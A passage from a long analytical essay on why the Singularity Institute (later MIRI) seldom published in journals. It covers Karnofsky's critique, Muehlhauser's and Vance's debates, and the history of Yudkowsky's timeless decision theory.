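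Karnofsky's main complaint there was that the institute resisted feedback. A charity can fail for years without finding out, whereas a business that makes something nobody wants soon loses money. He therefore looked for charities that set themselves tests, and he thought the institute had passed up chances to do so, such as seeking endorsements from impressive people or making harmless inventions that outsiders could recognise as good. The institute's new strategic plan made it more open, but he found no clear measures of success in the plan, only basic goals such as designing a new website and vague ones such as publishing more papers.

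He thought tests were especially important for this group, because its staff hoped to develop safe AGI before anyone else developed AGI at all, and because they seemed to believe they were unusually rational. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But he wrote that good essays about what makes a great basketball player wouldn't show that their author could play. Successful companies, prestigious awards or clear innovations would have impressed him more.

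According to Karnofsky, this belief also protected the institute from criticism. When others rejected its arguments, the staff often seemed to conclude that those people were less rational, rather than sharpening or re-examining the arguments. He added that the institute published little for the size of its staff, and that its core staff seemed to spend more time on blog posts and rationality training than on Friendly AI.

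The institute's famous supporters didn't reassure Karnofsky. Peter Thiel gave it money but seemed to want faster innovation in general. The inventor Ray Kurzweil seemed to think safety would come from openness and strong institutions. Karnofsky had found no public statement in which either man agreed with the institute's particular views, and he said clear statements from them would change his mind somewhat.

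Karnofsky argued that a donor had nothing to judge the institute by, and that most organisations with nothing to show aren't secretly excellent. He warned that people tend to forget this because the organisations they have heard of are mostly the successful ones. This criticism is closest to the charge that the staff avoided tests, though he didn't say they were afraid of failing or claim to know that they had no results.

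### Muehlhauser's reply

In a long reply in July 2012, Muehlhauser agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, and said that clear writing took time, money and capable people who would accept a charity's salary. He also agreed that the institute generally lacked impressive endorsements, and said that, as far as he knew, it hadn't tried very hard to get any. His one good example of outside recognition was the latest edition of the leading AI textbook, which gave several pages to AI risk and discussed Yudkowsky's work, but left out the much larger academic field of machine ethics.

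He was less convincing about tests. He said, correctly, that quick feedback is hard to get in research about events that may be thirty years away. But he then mentioned the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, which worked on the same kind of question and had many peer-reviewed publications and some major awards. So outsiders could test work on this subject. Bostrom's group had a university behind it, but the Singularity Institute could have submitted papers to the same journals.

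Muehlhauser rejected the idea that rational people must be rich or famous, since inherited money and hard work matter more. He thought the staff were more rational than most people, but said that he and the rest of the staff had often overestimated their rationality. He also said that the institute's leaders had been pretty irrational about running it.

He said the institute's output was low because until very recently it had lacked the money and supporters to start forming a Friendly AI team, so it had concentrated on building a movement. The staff had likewise told GiveWell (2011) that they were still laying the basic groundwork. But writing a journal article doesn't require a team that costs millions of dollars a year.

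Shortly after Karnofsky's post appeared, Muehlhauser also told a story that suggests a less sinister reason for the missed tests. When he became executive director, he phoned the institute's official advisers. Most were pleased to hear from him and said nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice. This made him want to say that the institute had tried "every method except the method of trying". People who never consulted their own advisers may simply not have got round to seeking endorsements or submitting papers to journals, which would be a failure of discipline rather than an attempt to hide.

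Other evidence suggests that the staff weren't avoiding outside judgment altogether. Someone who had offered to help the institute recalled that its visiting fellows programme had a points system that mostly rewarded popular LessWrong posts and conference papers. People who wanted to escape review would be unlikely to reward conference papers, even if the review was light.

### What Karnofsky revised

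Karnofsky had changed his view of AI risk by September 2016, when he published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He gave the details in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

In 2012 he assumed that every important topic has its experts. Since hardly any experts supported the institute, he supposed that they had strong arguments against it and weren't bothering to state them. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He gathered that many of their colleagues had no interest in the subject, or didn't want to seem unserious by discussing it, but had no particular reason for dismissing it.

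Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's mind the most. When he skimmed it before publication, it seemed to make much the same case as the institute had, only more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it got a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem, and Karnofsky found the criticisms he saw unpersuasive. He had suspected that there were experts with strong hidden arguments, but a conference on the subject in early 2015 convinced him that there weren't. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

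He also gave less weight to measurable feedback than before, and thought MIRI had become better run and more focused. These are large changes, and they weaken one of his arguments from 2012. The lack of expert support had been poor evidence that the institute was wrong about the danger of AI.

The institute may not have had good unpublished research. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, gave it $500,000 in 2016, partly as a reward for having described the problem early, but had reservations about its research. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), Open Philanthropy's technical advisers thought that the institute's mathematical work had less potential to reduce the risk than other research. They agreed that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within twenty years.

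The success of *Superintelligence* also supports the charge that the institute had worthwhile ideas but didn't write them up well enough. Karnofsky thought the book's message was barely different from the institute's, but Bostrom had stated it in a form that academics would read.

### Yudkowsky's difficulty with scholarly writing

The best evidence for that charge came from Muehlhauser in June 2012. A critic of academic papers had suggested that the institute just write well-organised blog posts with citations, which would take fairly little effort. Muehlhauser replied that this might take much more effort than the critic thought, and that Yudkowsky, for example, "finds it very difficult to do that kind of work". This was why Yudkowsky's papers still read like long blog posts and had so few references. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* had none, although philosophers had been discussing its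 subject for centuries.

Muehlhauser had good reasons to be discreet about this, because he ran the institute, Yudkowsky was its best-known researcher, and the remark made neither of them look good. He had also worked with Yudkowsky for more than a year. The remark is second-hand, but it matches Yudkowsky's own complaints about writing slowly.

It is also consistent with an earlier remark by Yudkowsky. In December 2008 he said that his decision theory would be hard to write up, and that he might not get around to it unless a doctorate was at stake. A year later he was complaining about status games instead. He may have believed both. But finding the writing very hard is a much less flattering reason than refusing to play status games, and people who have both reasons tend to mention only the more flattering one.

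Because of this difficulty, a paper that took Shulman a month might have taken Yudkowsky three, and the institute would have been right to allow for the extra two months. But it could have found him a co-author, as busy scientists do. It did this only later, when Muehlhauser and his research assistants took on much of the searching for references and Rachael Briggs got a grant to write up the decision theory. In 2009 a LessWrong reader who couldn't check the theory had already suggested earning some money and donating it to pay someone to finish the theory.

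One reader took Muehlhauser's remark as an argument for writing papers. If Yudkowsky found citations and careful structure difficult, the reader argued, practice would make him a better scholar. It would also show younger members of the community that nobody was too talented to acknowledge earlier work, and it might save him from reinventing something.

Yudkowsky's trouble with papers can't explain the whole record, though. Shulman and Salamon could evidently write them, and what they lacked was time.

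### "Is That Your True Rejection?"

Yudkowsky had answered critics who asked for credentials a year before CronoDAS complained. *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008) describes people who hear about superintelligence and Friendly AI, dislike the ideas at once and, if asked why, say that Yudkowsky has no PhD. He thought this usually wasn't their true reason, by which he meant whatever first caused them to reject the ideas, even if they could give a better reason. He thought they had usually put the ideas in a category such as science fiction or doomsday cults, and then looked for something respectable to say.

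He offered two signs of this. The same people didn't mention his missing PhD when he wrote about rationality, and he expected that if he got one, they would say that lots of people have PhDs and that he should come back with tenure at a major university. His example was Eric Drexler, who had proposed building machines out of individual molecules. Critics asked Drexler for technical details or a doctorate. Drexler spent six years on the details and got a doctorate for them, but as far as Yudkowsky had heard, the critics didn't change their minds.

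The economist Robin Hanson replied that people may not have a single true objection. They may weigh several things, including whether you have a PhD, whether people with PhDs have examined your claims, and what those people said. He also told Yudkowsky to worry less about average people, who are almost impossible to persuade of an unusual idea, and more about experts who could build on his work.

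Others disputed the Drexler example. According to one commenter, chemists ignored his book because it didn't say how anyone could make the molecules. If so, he had supplied plenty of details but not the ones they needed, and their objection was sincere. Another commenter thought a doctorate in science would improve Yudkowsky's ideas, because students build careful models and then watch most of them fail when they test them. (A graduate student in computer vision answered that he spent most of his days programming for sociologists.)

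Yudkowsky offered to write a PhD thesis on his decision theory if a university would let him skip the coursework, and he still called this a standing offer after LessWrong opened. A commenter told him that British and Australasian universities required only a thesis and suggested a philosopher in Australia to write to. The offer counts against the idea that he was afraid of examiners. It would count for more if he had followed up the suggestion, since an open invitation to professors shows less willingness to be examined than an application does.

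In December 2009 he made a similar complaint to CronoDAS. He said that whatever he achieved, his critics found something else he hadn't. First they wanted him to invent something new, and when he did, they wanted it in a journal. He was sure that if he ever managed that, they would ask which prominent scholars supported him, and then whether the whole field agreed. He said the only part of this endless sequence he enjoyed was figuring something out.

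Only the first two of those demands had been made. He predicted the rest, but he hadn't met the second, so he couldn't know how the people making it would respond if he did. The demands are also less unreasonable when they come from different people. A donor may want to see a publication, while a philosopher who has read it wants to know how it answers the usual objections. Even a single critic may fairly ask for more as the claims get bigger, because a clear argument is enough for an interesting idea about Newcomb's problem, but a plan to make the world's first AGI safe needs a lot more than one paper.

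His reply works against a critic who has changed their demands before, or who wouldn't care about the thing they are asking for if they got it. A commenter who used to work in sales described an easy way to identify such critics. When a customer says they would buy a product if only it had some feature, the salesman asks whether they would buy it if he could supply that feature. A critic who says yes to a similar question has made a commitment, while one who immediately thinks of another condition probably has some other objection.

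Karnofsky does well on this test because he said in advance which kinds of evidence would move him, and he did change his mind about AI risk when experts took it seriously. His stated objection was at least a large part of his real one. The philosopher who refereed a later decision theory paper by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares also counts against Yudkowsky's theory of his critics. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the referee reports recommending that the journal allow a second revision, but the editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after the first. The referee knew that both men came from outside academia, but objected to the paper's content.

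Without a test of this kind, the reply would excuse anything. An inventor with a perpetual motion machine could also say that physicists have already made up their minds and would only ask for another trial if the machine passed one. He might be right about the physicists, but we would still want to see the trial. Refusing to meet a demand doesn't show that it is insincere, and the institute had no journal article with which to test whether its critics' demand was sincere.

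Yudkowsky wrote that both sides of a disagreement should ask themselves whether they are giving their true reasons. The institute's staff could have asked this about their decision not to publish in journals. By his definition, their true reason was whatever led them to put a finished report on their own website instead of submitting it to a journal. Their critics' motives don't affect what that reason was.

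## Whether the reasons fit together

The three reasons mostly fit together because the staff were usually talking about different work. Shulman cited secrecy and recruiting in November 2011 when a reader asked about research on AGI. Muehlhauser was explaining why the institute didn't push harder to get into journals, and he didn't mention danger in either of his 2011 lists of reasons. The reasons would contradict one another if each had to justify the whole publication record, because work can't be both too dangerous to publish and suitable for a blog, and people who despise academic approval shouldn't want prestige.

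### Which reason covers which work

The institute's work falls roughly into four kinds. "Goal stability" in the table means keeping an AI's goals fixed while it rewrites itself.

| Kind of work | Danger | Effort | Recruiting | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insights into general intelligence | Applies, to blogs as well as journals | Not needed | Explains slow progress, but not silence | Whether there was much to withhold |
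| Decision theory and goal stability | Fails for timeless decision theory; may have applied to goal stability before 2013 | Applies, since the theory was unfinished and Yudkowsky found papers hard to write | Applies from 2006, when Yudkowsky turned to essays and then a book | Why he could write a long report but not an article |
| Arguments about AI risk and strategy | Fails | Weak, since staff had already written conference papers | Weak, since Yudkowsky's essays and book mostly took up his own time | Why no journal article appeared before 2012 |
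| Essays on rationality | Fails | Applies, since the readers were online | Applies, since the essays were the recruiting | Nothing |

Yudkowsky's essays don't need a reason for staying out of journals, because nobody expected him to submit them. For insights into general intelligence, the danger of publishing would be reason enough to withhold them. But this reason fits poorly with the recruiting one, because the more time Yudkowsky spent recruiting, the less research he can have done that needed to stay secret. Both reasons can be true if the amount of secret work was fairly small, as a decent run of sessions with Herreshoff in 2009 would be.

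The reasons are weakest for work on AI risk and strategy, where none of them explains much. Nobody at the institute said that a paper on arms races would help someone build an AGI, and Shulman and Salamon had already done much of the reading and drafting for their conference papers. The most likely explanation is that they started late. Their first conference papers date from 2009, the staff told GiveWell in early 2011 that they were trying to publish in journals, and the first articles came out in 2012. Journals are slow, so two busy people could hardly have gone much faster. Before 2009 Yudkowsky was the only author, and he put his arguments about risk into two book chapters.

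The reasons also started to apply at different times. Yudkowsky put *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* online in 2004, so danger can't explain why he didn't send it to a journal. He didn't begin the recruiting essays until 2006, so effort is the only stated reason that could apply to the two years before that.

### Secrecy and open discussion

In the same set of answers in December 2011, Muehlhauser praised open research in the style of the Polymath Project and said that a Friendly AI textbook shouldn't explain how to build highly dangerous AI. These positions seem compatible, because his example of open research was decision theory, and the decision theory on LessWrong left out the parts that a careless builder would most need.

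Wei Dai's own theory is a good example. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), he imagined an AI with source code *S* that receives an input and must return an output. The AI considers the programs that might describe its world and finds where they run *S*. It works out what would happen for each output it could return, then returns the best one. Dai simply assumed that the AI had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to do the working out. He said that nobody knew how to handle this kind of mathematical uncertainty, and he had the AI try every possible output only to keep the explanation simple. Anyone trying to build an AGI from his post would still have had to invent nearly everything that makes a machine intelligent.

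Yudkowsky's outline of his theory has the same gap. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* assumes a diagram of what causes what, and he noted that understanding the causes of things in the real world is "an AI-complete problem", meaning one as hard as building an AGI. He also thought that an AI that used causal decision theory and could rewrite itself would switch to a crippled form of his theory. If he was right, a self-improving AI could have found much of the theory on its own, so keeping it secret would have achieved little.

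This contradiction mostly disappears once decision theory is separated from insights into general intelligence. It is still hard to decide which of the two a new result belongs to before anyone has seen what it leads to. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff kept some work quiet in 2009. If it included the problem in their 2013 paper on tiling agents, they misclassified that problem, because it now looks harmless.

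### Status and prestige

An organisation can include both Yudkowsky, who despised status games, and Muehlhauser, who was glad of prestige. Yudkowsky's rule of December 2009 allowed for both attitudes, because it kept people who worked directly on Friendly AI research from writing papers and left everyone else free to publish. Shulman and Salamon could therefore write for academics without anyone being inconsistent.

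Yudkowsky's rule applies to staff according to their job, though, whereas the danger reason concerns what the work contains. Under both, nobody should publish a secret insight into general intelligence, and Shulman may publish a paper on arms races. But the danger reason allows a core researcher to publish harmless work, which Yudkowsky's rule discourages.

Yudkowsky's work on decision theory counted as direct research. Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, a short online biography, describes him as mainly concerned with developing Friendly AI, and gives as an example a decision theory for agents that keep stable preferences while rewriting their own code. This work also had the most obvious academic readers of any of his research, since philosophers had been arguing about decision theories for decades. Under his own rule, Yudkowsky should have left the papers to someone else, but nobody else at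 the institute knew the theory as well.

His standing offer to write a PhD thesis on the theory is harder to reconcile with the rule. Other people can read a thesis, so he can't have thought the theory was too dangerous to share. A thesis is also much longer than an article, so the work of writing can't have put him off completely. He was willing to write up core research for academics if they gave him a doctorate, yet he wanted core researchers to care about reality rather than appearances.

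He may have changed his mind, or thought a doctorate would be useful enough to justify one exception. But he had also predicted that getting a PhD wouldn't satisfy his critics. Separating the kinds of work doesn't remove this contradiction, because he was talking about the same theory both times.

### Urgency and years of essays

Yudkowsky warned in January 2010 that it was "crunch time", after he had spent several years writing general essays. The two are consistent if the essays were a way to attract recruits, as he intended.

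It is less clear that the institute counted the time spent on essays and papers in the same way, though urgency was a reason to be strict about both. Suppose a journal article takes 200 hours and one of Yudkowsky's posts took him four. One article would then take as long as 50 posts, which is less than two months' work at the post a day he often aimed for. Both figures are guesses, but he could have made a similar comparison at the time. In his public answers, Muehlhauser emphasized the hours that an article takes and the months that a journal adds. The staff said much less about what the hundredth essay added to the first ninety-nine, or when the essays would have brought in enough people.

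### What timeless decision theory says

Timeless decision theory is the best test case because it was harmless, central to the institute's research, and about a problem philosophers already discussed in journals.

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only box B, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so your choice can't change what is in them. Under causal decision theory, you should take both, because you get an extra $1,000 either way. But if the predictor is right about 99% of the people who make each choice, those who take only box B get $990,000 on average, and those who take both get $11,000.

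Under evidential decision theory, you choose the action you would be happiest to learn you had taken, so you take only box B. But the theory leads to bad choices in other problems. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a gene makes people likely to chew gum and also likely to get dangerous throat abscesses, while the gum gives some protection against the abscesses. An evidential decision theorist would avoid gum, because chewing it would be a sign of having the gene. But chewing gum doesn't affect whether you have the gene, so avoiding it only loses you the protection.

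Yudkowsky wanted a theory that got both cases right. His outline explains the main idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. You could know exactly how both machines are built and still not know the answer. If you then hear that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you know what the one on Venus shows, although neither affects the other. An ordinary causal diagram misses this connection, because it implies that once you know how both machines started, anything you still don't know about one is unrelated to the other. Yudkowsky therefore added the result of the calculation to the diagram as a separate item, with arrows to both displays.

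In Newcomb's problem, your reasoning is like the calculation. The predictor has worked out the result of your reasoning, and you are about to act on that result, so it determines both what is in box B and what you choose. You should choose as if you were setting the result, which means taking only box B. The gene isn't based on a prediction of your decision, so you can chew the gum.

The outline also gives a formula in which the agent adds up *U*(*O*) × *P*(*O* if this computation gives *A*) over all possible outcomes *O* for each action *A*, and takes the action with the highest total. *U*(*O*) is how much the agent values an outcome, and *P* is the probability of that outcome if the agent's own computation gave *A* as its answer. In causal decision theory, the agent does a similar sum but imagines changing only its physical act. For Newcomb's problem, that means changing the movement of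 its hand while leaving the predictor's forecast as it was.

### From hints to an outline

Danger doesn't explain why the theory stayed out of journals. In December 2009 Yudkowsky told CronoDAS that it was rare in that he could talk about it openly and other people seemed to be making progress on it. (This also implies that there were other ideas he couldn't talk about openly.)

Yudkowsky had still been slow to describe timeless decision theory. When a LessWrong reader asked for a short abstract of what he had, without explanations, he replied that it was too huge and linked to somebody else's dissertation on Newcomb's problem. Dai wrote his own theory partly because there seemed "little hope" that Yudkowsky would publish his any time soon. Under Dai's post, a reader complained that people kept referring to timeless decision theory as if it were real, when Yudkowsky hadn't published it. Dai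 asked why Yudkowsky hadn't said earlier that the theory was mainly about uncertainty over the results of computations, which would have saved people a lot of guessing.

Yudkowsky posted the outline on 19 August 2009 in answer to Dai. He said a proper explanation seemed to need a short book, and he wasn't sure writing it would be the best use of his time. This is the effort reason applied to a book. Nobody needed a whole book to start with, and a journal article would have been much shorter.

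### Wei Dai's standard of detail

Dai disagreed with Yudkowsky's claim that a competent philosopher could reconstruct the theory from the outline. He proposed that a scientific publication should describe an idea in enough detail that a reader can find any flaw in it. If the theory were wrong, he argued, someone trying to reconstruct it would get stuck, not knowing whether the mistake was theirs or Yudkowsky's and unable to convince Yudkowsky that it was his. Most people would give up or never start. Another reader said it would be easier to invent a decision theory from scratch than to check this one.

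Dai's standard applies to blog posts and journal articles alike, regardless of prestige, so Yudkowsky couldn't dismiss it as a status game.

Dai was a little too pessimistic about the outline, because people did find problems with it. One commenter imagined entering a program in a prisoner's dilemma contest against programs that use Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Each program gets 5 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. The opposing programs assign equal probability to meeting a program like themselves and meeting one that always defects. Their expected score is 2.5 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so they cooperate. Against them, your program would get 6 points if it always defects but only 5 if it uses the theory, so you would do better to enter a program that doesn't use the theory, even if you use it yourself.

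The computer scientist Gary Drescher described another difficulty in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010). He started from the outline's instructions for drawing the diagram, so the outline contained enough detail for a determined expert to work with.

However, Yudkowsky's answer to the contest example shows what Dai was worried about. He said that if he wanted to defend his original claim, he would say that the example was outside the class of problems the theory covered, and that he had already listed this kind of case as unsolved. This may well be right. But according to the outline, the theory gives good answers to most such problems if you set up the diagram correctly, and the outline doesn't fully explain how to do that. So a defender can nearly always say that a critic has drawn the diagram wrongly or chosen an unsuitable problem.

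Yudkowsky also admitted to Dai that part of the theory wasn't yet precise, and he refused to hide this with Greek letters. An unfinished theory is a more convincing reason than danger, cost or recruiting, but it doesn't rule out a paper. An author can state which parts are precise and which are only sketches, as Yudkowsky had just done in a blog comment.

### The report and the journals

The institute issued Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* in 2010. In the abstract, Yudkowsky promises the right answers for Newcomb's problem and the abscess gene, and mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The report is 111 pages long, but he put off the formal version of the theory until he had justified the idea, and never got back to it. One reader who skipped to the end found a note that the manuscript had been cut off there, followed by a bibliography with a single entry. Another pointed out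 that the prisoner's dilemma result was missing. By June 2011 the institute had posted a tidier copy with three pages of references but little else added.

Readers who liked the report praised its clear explanations of causal reasoning. One of them had hoped for at least one formal advance on what people already knew from LessWrong, but found none. Another asked Yudkowsky to cut it to about a dozen pages.

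Lack of time can't be the whole explanation. Yudkowsky wrote a report several times the length of a normal article while his book on rationality was supposedly his priority. He spent those pages persuading newcomers that the problem mattered, and hardly any on the precision that Dai had asked for. Reviewers would probably have sent the report back for lacking that precision.

Philosophy journals were publishing related work at the time. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who later refereed Yudkowsky's work, wrote about similar theories in 2022 and cited a 2010 article by Christopher Meacham in *Philosophical Studies* and a 2011 article by Wolfgang Spohn in *Synthese*. Spohn's title says that causal decision theorists should take only one box. The subject itself therefore wasn't the obstacle, though Meacham and Spohn were academic philosophers, so their success doesn't prove that an outsider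 would have been published.

Getting a paper into a journal could still be hard, so an author who expected rejection had some reason to hesitate. One researcher told LessWrong readers that he had sent a large number of philosophy journals his paper on a decision-based approach to a different puzzle about probability. He rewrote it several times, but every journal eventually rejected it, and the reviewers disagreed about what was wrong with his explanations.

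*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), a version written for philosophers, came seven years after the report. It renamed the theory and set out formal versions of the causal, evidential and functional theories so that readers could compare them on the same problems. Nate Soares was by then MIRI's executive director. Schwarz refereed the paper and recommended a second revision. One reader of his criticisms thought it most notable that such a well-qualified philosopher had found the paper potentially publishable.

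In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why the theory has trouble gaining support among academic philosophers, separately from why he thinks it is wrong. He could argue against the theory because Yudkowsky and Soares had written it down in enough detail. Dai had wanted this in 2009, and it happened even though the journal rejected their paper.

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill wrote in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that many people in the rationality community took the theory very seriously, but academic decision theorists didn't. He said he was writing partly because those academics had said little about it in public.

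A leading journal did publish a defence of the theory soon afterwards. "Cheating Death in Damascus", by the philosopher Ben Levinstein and Soares, appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, eleven years after Yudkowsky's outline. Muehlhauser had told the institute in 2011 to aim for that journal. The paper by Yudkowsky and Soares was still a preprint when Schwarz cited it in 2022.

By then the institute had stopped following Yudkowsky's rule that core researchers should leave papers to other people. Soares did core research and had co-written an article for one of philosophy's most prestigious journals. Yudkowsky had broken the rule too, since his name comes first on the paper that Schwarz refereed.

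## Whether papers would have brought readers, recruits and criticism

The effort and recruiting reasons both depend on the assumption that papers would have gained the institute little. If one article could have brought in a good researcher, it would have been worth 200 hours, and writing it would have been a form of recruiting. Muehlhauser argued for papers in March 2011 and June 2012, and against journals in between.

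### What Muehlhauser expected from journals

*How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* listed five benefits of publishing. Donors would find the institute more credible. Its views would look less like a cult's. Staff would spend less time on questions such as why they couldn't just program an AI to maximise human happiness, because they could hand people a short article instead of dozens of interlinked blog posts. Able researchers elsewhere might make progress on Friendly AI. The arguments would also attract criticism, some of it valid.

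Only some of these need a journal, since anyone can put a short, well-referenced answer to a common question on a website. Peer review matters more for donors and for specialists who are short of time. Muehlhauser's example of a specialist was Gert-Jan Lokhorst, who was interested in machine ethics. Muehlhauser didn't know whether Lokhorst had heard of Yudkowsky. If he had, he might not have wanted to risk spending time on work that hadn't appeared in a journal.

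Muehlhauser estimated that he had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics, and he thought the field hadn't caught up with where Yudkowsky had been in about 2001. If so, the institute had lost ten years of potential help by keeping to its own website. But this was one enthusiast's opinion, and the field may have seemed behind because researchers had read Yudkowsky's ideas and disagreed with them.

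His own history is some evidence that academic writing can attract recruits. He thought the Singularity was silly when he had read only bits of Ray Kurzweil, but changed his mind after he came across the arguments of Good, Yudkowsky and Chalmers, two of whom were academics. He then quit his IT job and spent eight hours a day on a paper and a book about Friendly AI.

### The debate of June 2012

By June 2012 Muehlhauser no longer agreed with either his March post or his April list of reasons against journals. He said so in a reply to *Why Academic Papers Are a Terrible Discussion Forum*, a LessWrong post by Alyssa Vance. Vance accepted that there were reasons to publish papers, such as prestige and promises to grant-makers, but argued that papers were a bad way for people to read, criticise and build on ideas.

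Her best argument was about speed. When each idea builds on earlier ones, progress depends on how soon people can respond, and a blog post gets comments within hours. Even long replies could come quickly. Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky's LessWrong critique of the institute with a long document in about three weeks.

Muehlhauser largely agreed, and said that almost all discussion of Friendly AI already took place outside papers. The day before, he had talked for three hours with Yudkowsky, Salamon and Paul Christiano. They had covered more ground than a 20-page paper could, because they shared so much background that nobody had written up. Shared background is a good reason to talk to colleagues, but leaving it unwritten keeps strangers from joining the discussion.

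He had answers to most of her other points.

| Vance's objection | Muehlhauser's answer |
|---|---|
| Journals commonly charge outsiders $30 or more for an article | The institute put all its papers on its own website |
| Hardly anyone reads academic publications | Few people read them in the journals, but far more read the copies online |
| Papers rarely persuade anyone of a philosophical argument, and had never persuaded her | They had persuaded other people |
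| Papers have prestige only in a small part of society | The institute cared unusually about that part |
| Academia selects for conformity | Plenty of journals would probably take the institute's papers, and some already had |
| The community's ideas came from conversations and mailing lists | So do the ideas in every new field, long before they reach journals |
| Reviewers are strict and often wrong | Reviewers of his two latest book chapters had sent useful and useless comments, and he had used only the useful ones |

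Vance replied that if most people read the papers on the institute's website, the staff could skip the journal and post them there in a more readable form. This is a good objection, and any readership figures Muehlhauser had would have supported it. Muehlhauser answered that busy people check whether something has passed peer review before they read it, wherever they find it. Another reader added that academics would rather cite a journal article than a web page. Someone else pointed out that in such a small field, anyone reviewing the literature would have to find the institute's papers and at least pretend to have read them.

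Muehlhauser gave five purposes for the papers. They would interest smart people whom cheaper methods hadn't reached and save the staff from explaining everything in person. They would win credibility with particular people the institute cared about and show that it could do serious research. Writing them would also force their authors to be clear and connect their claims to the evidence. He noticed that he hadn't listed producing original research, and decided not to add it. He also left out outside criticism, which was fifth on his 2011 list of benefits, although he did say that peer review often improved a paper.

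Vance also brought up how much time publishing can take. A graduate student had just told her about a paper that took hundreds of hours over a full year to get published. Muehlhauser replied that academics put up with this because their careers depend on satisfying advisers or getting into particular journals. He said the institute's researchers didn't face that pressure and would publish a paper elsewhere if a journal wanted 30 hours of revisions that didn't improve it.

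This answer weakens the argument about effort that Muehlhauser had made six months earlier. A group that doesn't need tenure can ignore the most prestigious journals and refuse pointless changes, so it should need less effort to publish an article than an academic does. It still has to do the reading and write carefully, but Muehlhauser now counted that work among the benefits.

The two also disagreed about why people ignore work that hasn't been peer reviewed. Vance thought the lack of peer review usually wasn't their real reason. Muehlhauser asked her to imagine a busy academic who receives Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* from one stranger and "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", a recent chapter with full references, from another. He thought the academic would obviously read the chapter. He was probably right, but an academic who reads a chapter may still do nothing about it, so he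 needed examples of people who had acted on what they read.

### People who came through papers

Vance asked for names. Muehlhauser said he was surveying important people who worked on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's whole future. He said many of them had been strongly influenced by Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* or by Nick Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste". He didn't yet have permission to share most of the answers, but he named two people he thought wouldn't mind, Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, and said both had come to the subject through Bostrom's paper.

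Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste" in the philosophy journal *Utilitas* in 2003. He argued that if people eventually settle other star systems, the future could contain so many lives that each year of delay loses a huge number of them. But extinction would lose them all, while a delay loses only a tiny fraction because the resources would last for billions of years. If the future could last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. He concluded that someone who wants to do the most good should care far more about safety than speed.

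Beckstead was a valuable recruit to the field. According to the EA Forum's page *Nick Beckstead*, he became a research fellow at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, where he oversaw much of its research and grant-making on global catastrophic risks. He later ran the FTX Future Fund, and resigned when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Matheny went on to direct IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and to become president of the RAND Corporation. An article with even a small chance of attracting someone like either of them would have been worth a few months of Salamon's time.

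But the paper was Bostrom's, and he wrote better for academics than anyone at the institute. Muehlhauser said that more people read Bostrom's papers online than in journals, so Beckstead and Matheny may have found the free copy. Beckstead might also have come to the subject through Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. He helped found its first American chapter as a graduate student, which would have put him in touch with people who worked on existential risk.

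Beckstead also became one of Bostrom's critics. In a blog post, *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead 2013), he accepted that humanity's long-term potential matters enormously, but denied that this makes reducing existential risk the best way to protect it, because many other actions could also change the distant future. So a single paper by Bostrom had attracted a researcher and, ten years later, a useful correction from him.

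Another LessWrong reader said Bostrom's papers had made them much more interested in the field, partly because of peer review but mostly because the papers were clear, rigorous and self-contained. A psychologist with a PhD, who was about to discuss joining the Center for Applied Rationality, thought more published research would make academics see the center or the institute as a place they could work. Under the recruiting reason, the institute would write papers after finding people, but these two readers' comments suggest that papers were also a way to find them.

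The institute's own papers did attract some criticism. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard quoted two sentences from "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", in which Muehlhauser and Salamon had written that learning good goals from reward and punishment might be no easier for an AI than specifying those goals would be for programmers. Hibbard called the paper excellent but thought this was too pessimistic about machines learning human values. He could say precisely which claim he rejected, whereas Muehlhauser complained that readers of an online debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson could interpret every other paragraph in five ways. Hibbard wasn't a new reader, though, since Yudkowsky had already criticised one of his proposals in a *Global Catastrophic Risks* chapter.

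Shulman reported that David Chalmers was frustrated that specialists had heard so little about the decision theory. Chalmers's frustration is better evidence of a lost opportunity. He had already found the work and liked it, so he didn't need a paper to convince him. As an academic philosopher, he also had a good idea of what would get other philosophers to read it. The report is second-hand, and Shulman made it while defending the institute's reputation, but he had no reason to invent a complaint that made the institute look worse.

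### Influence without a journal

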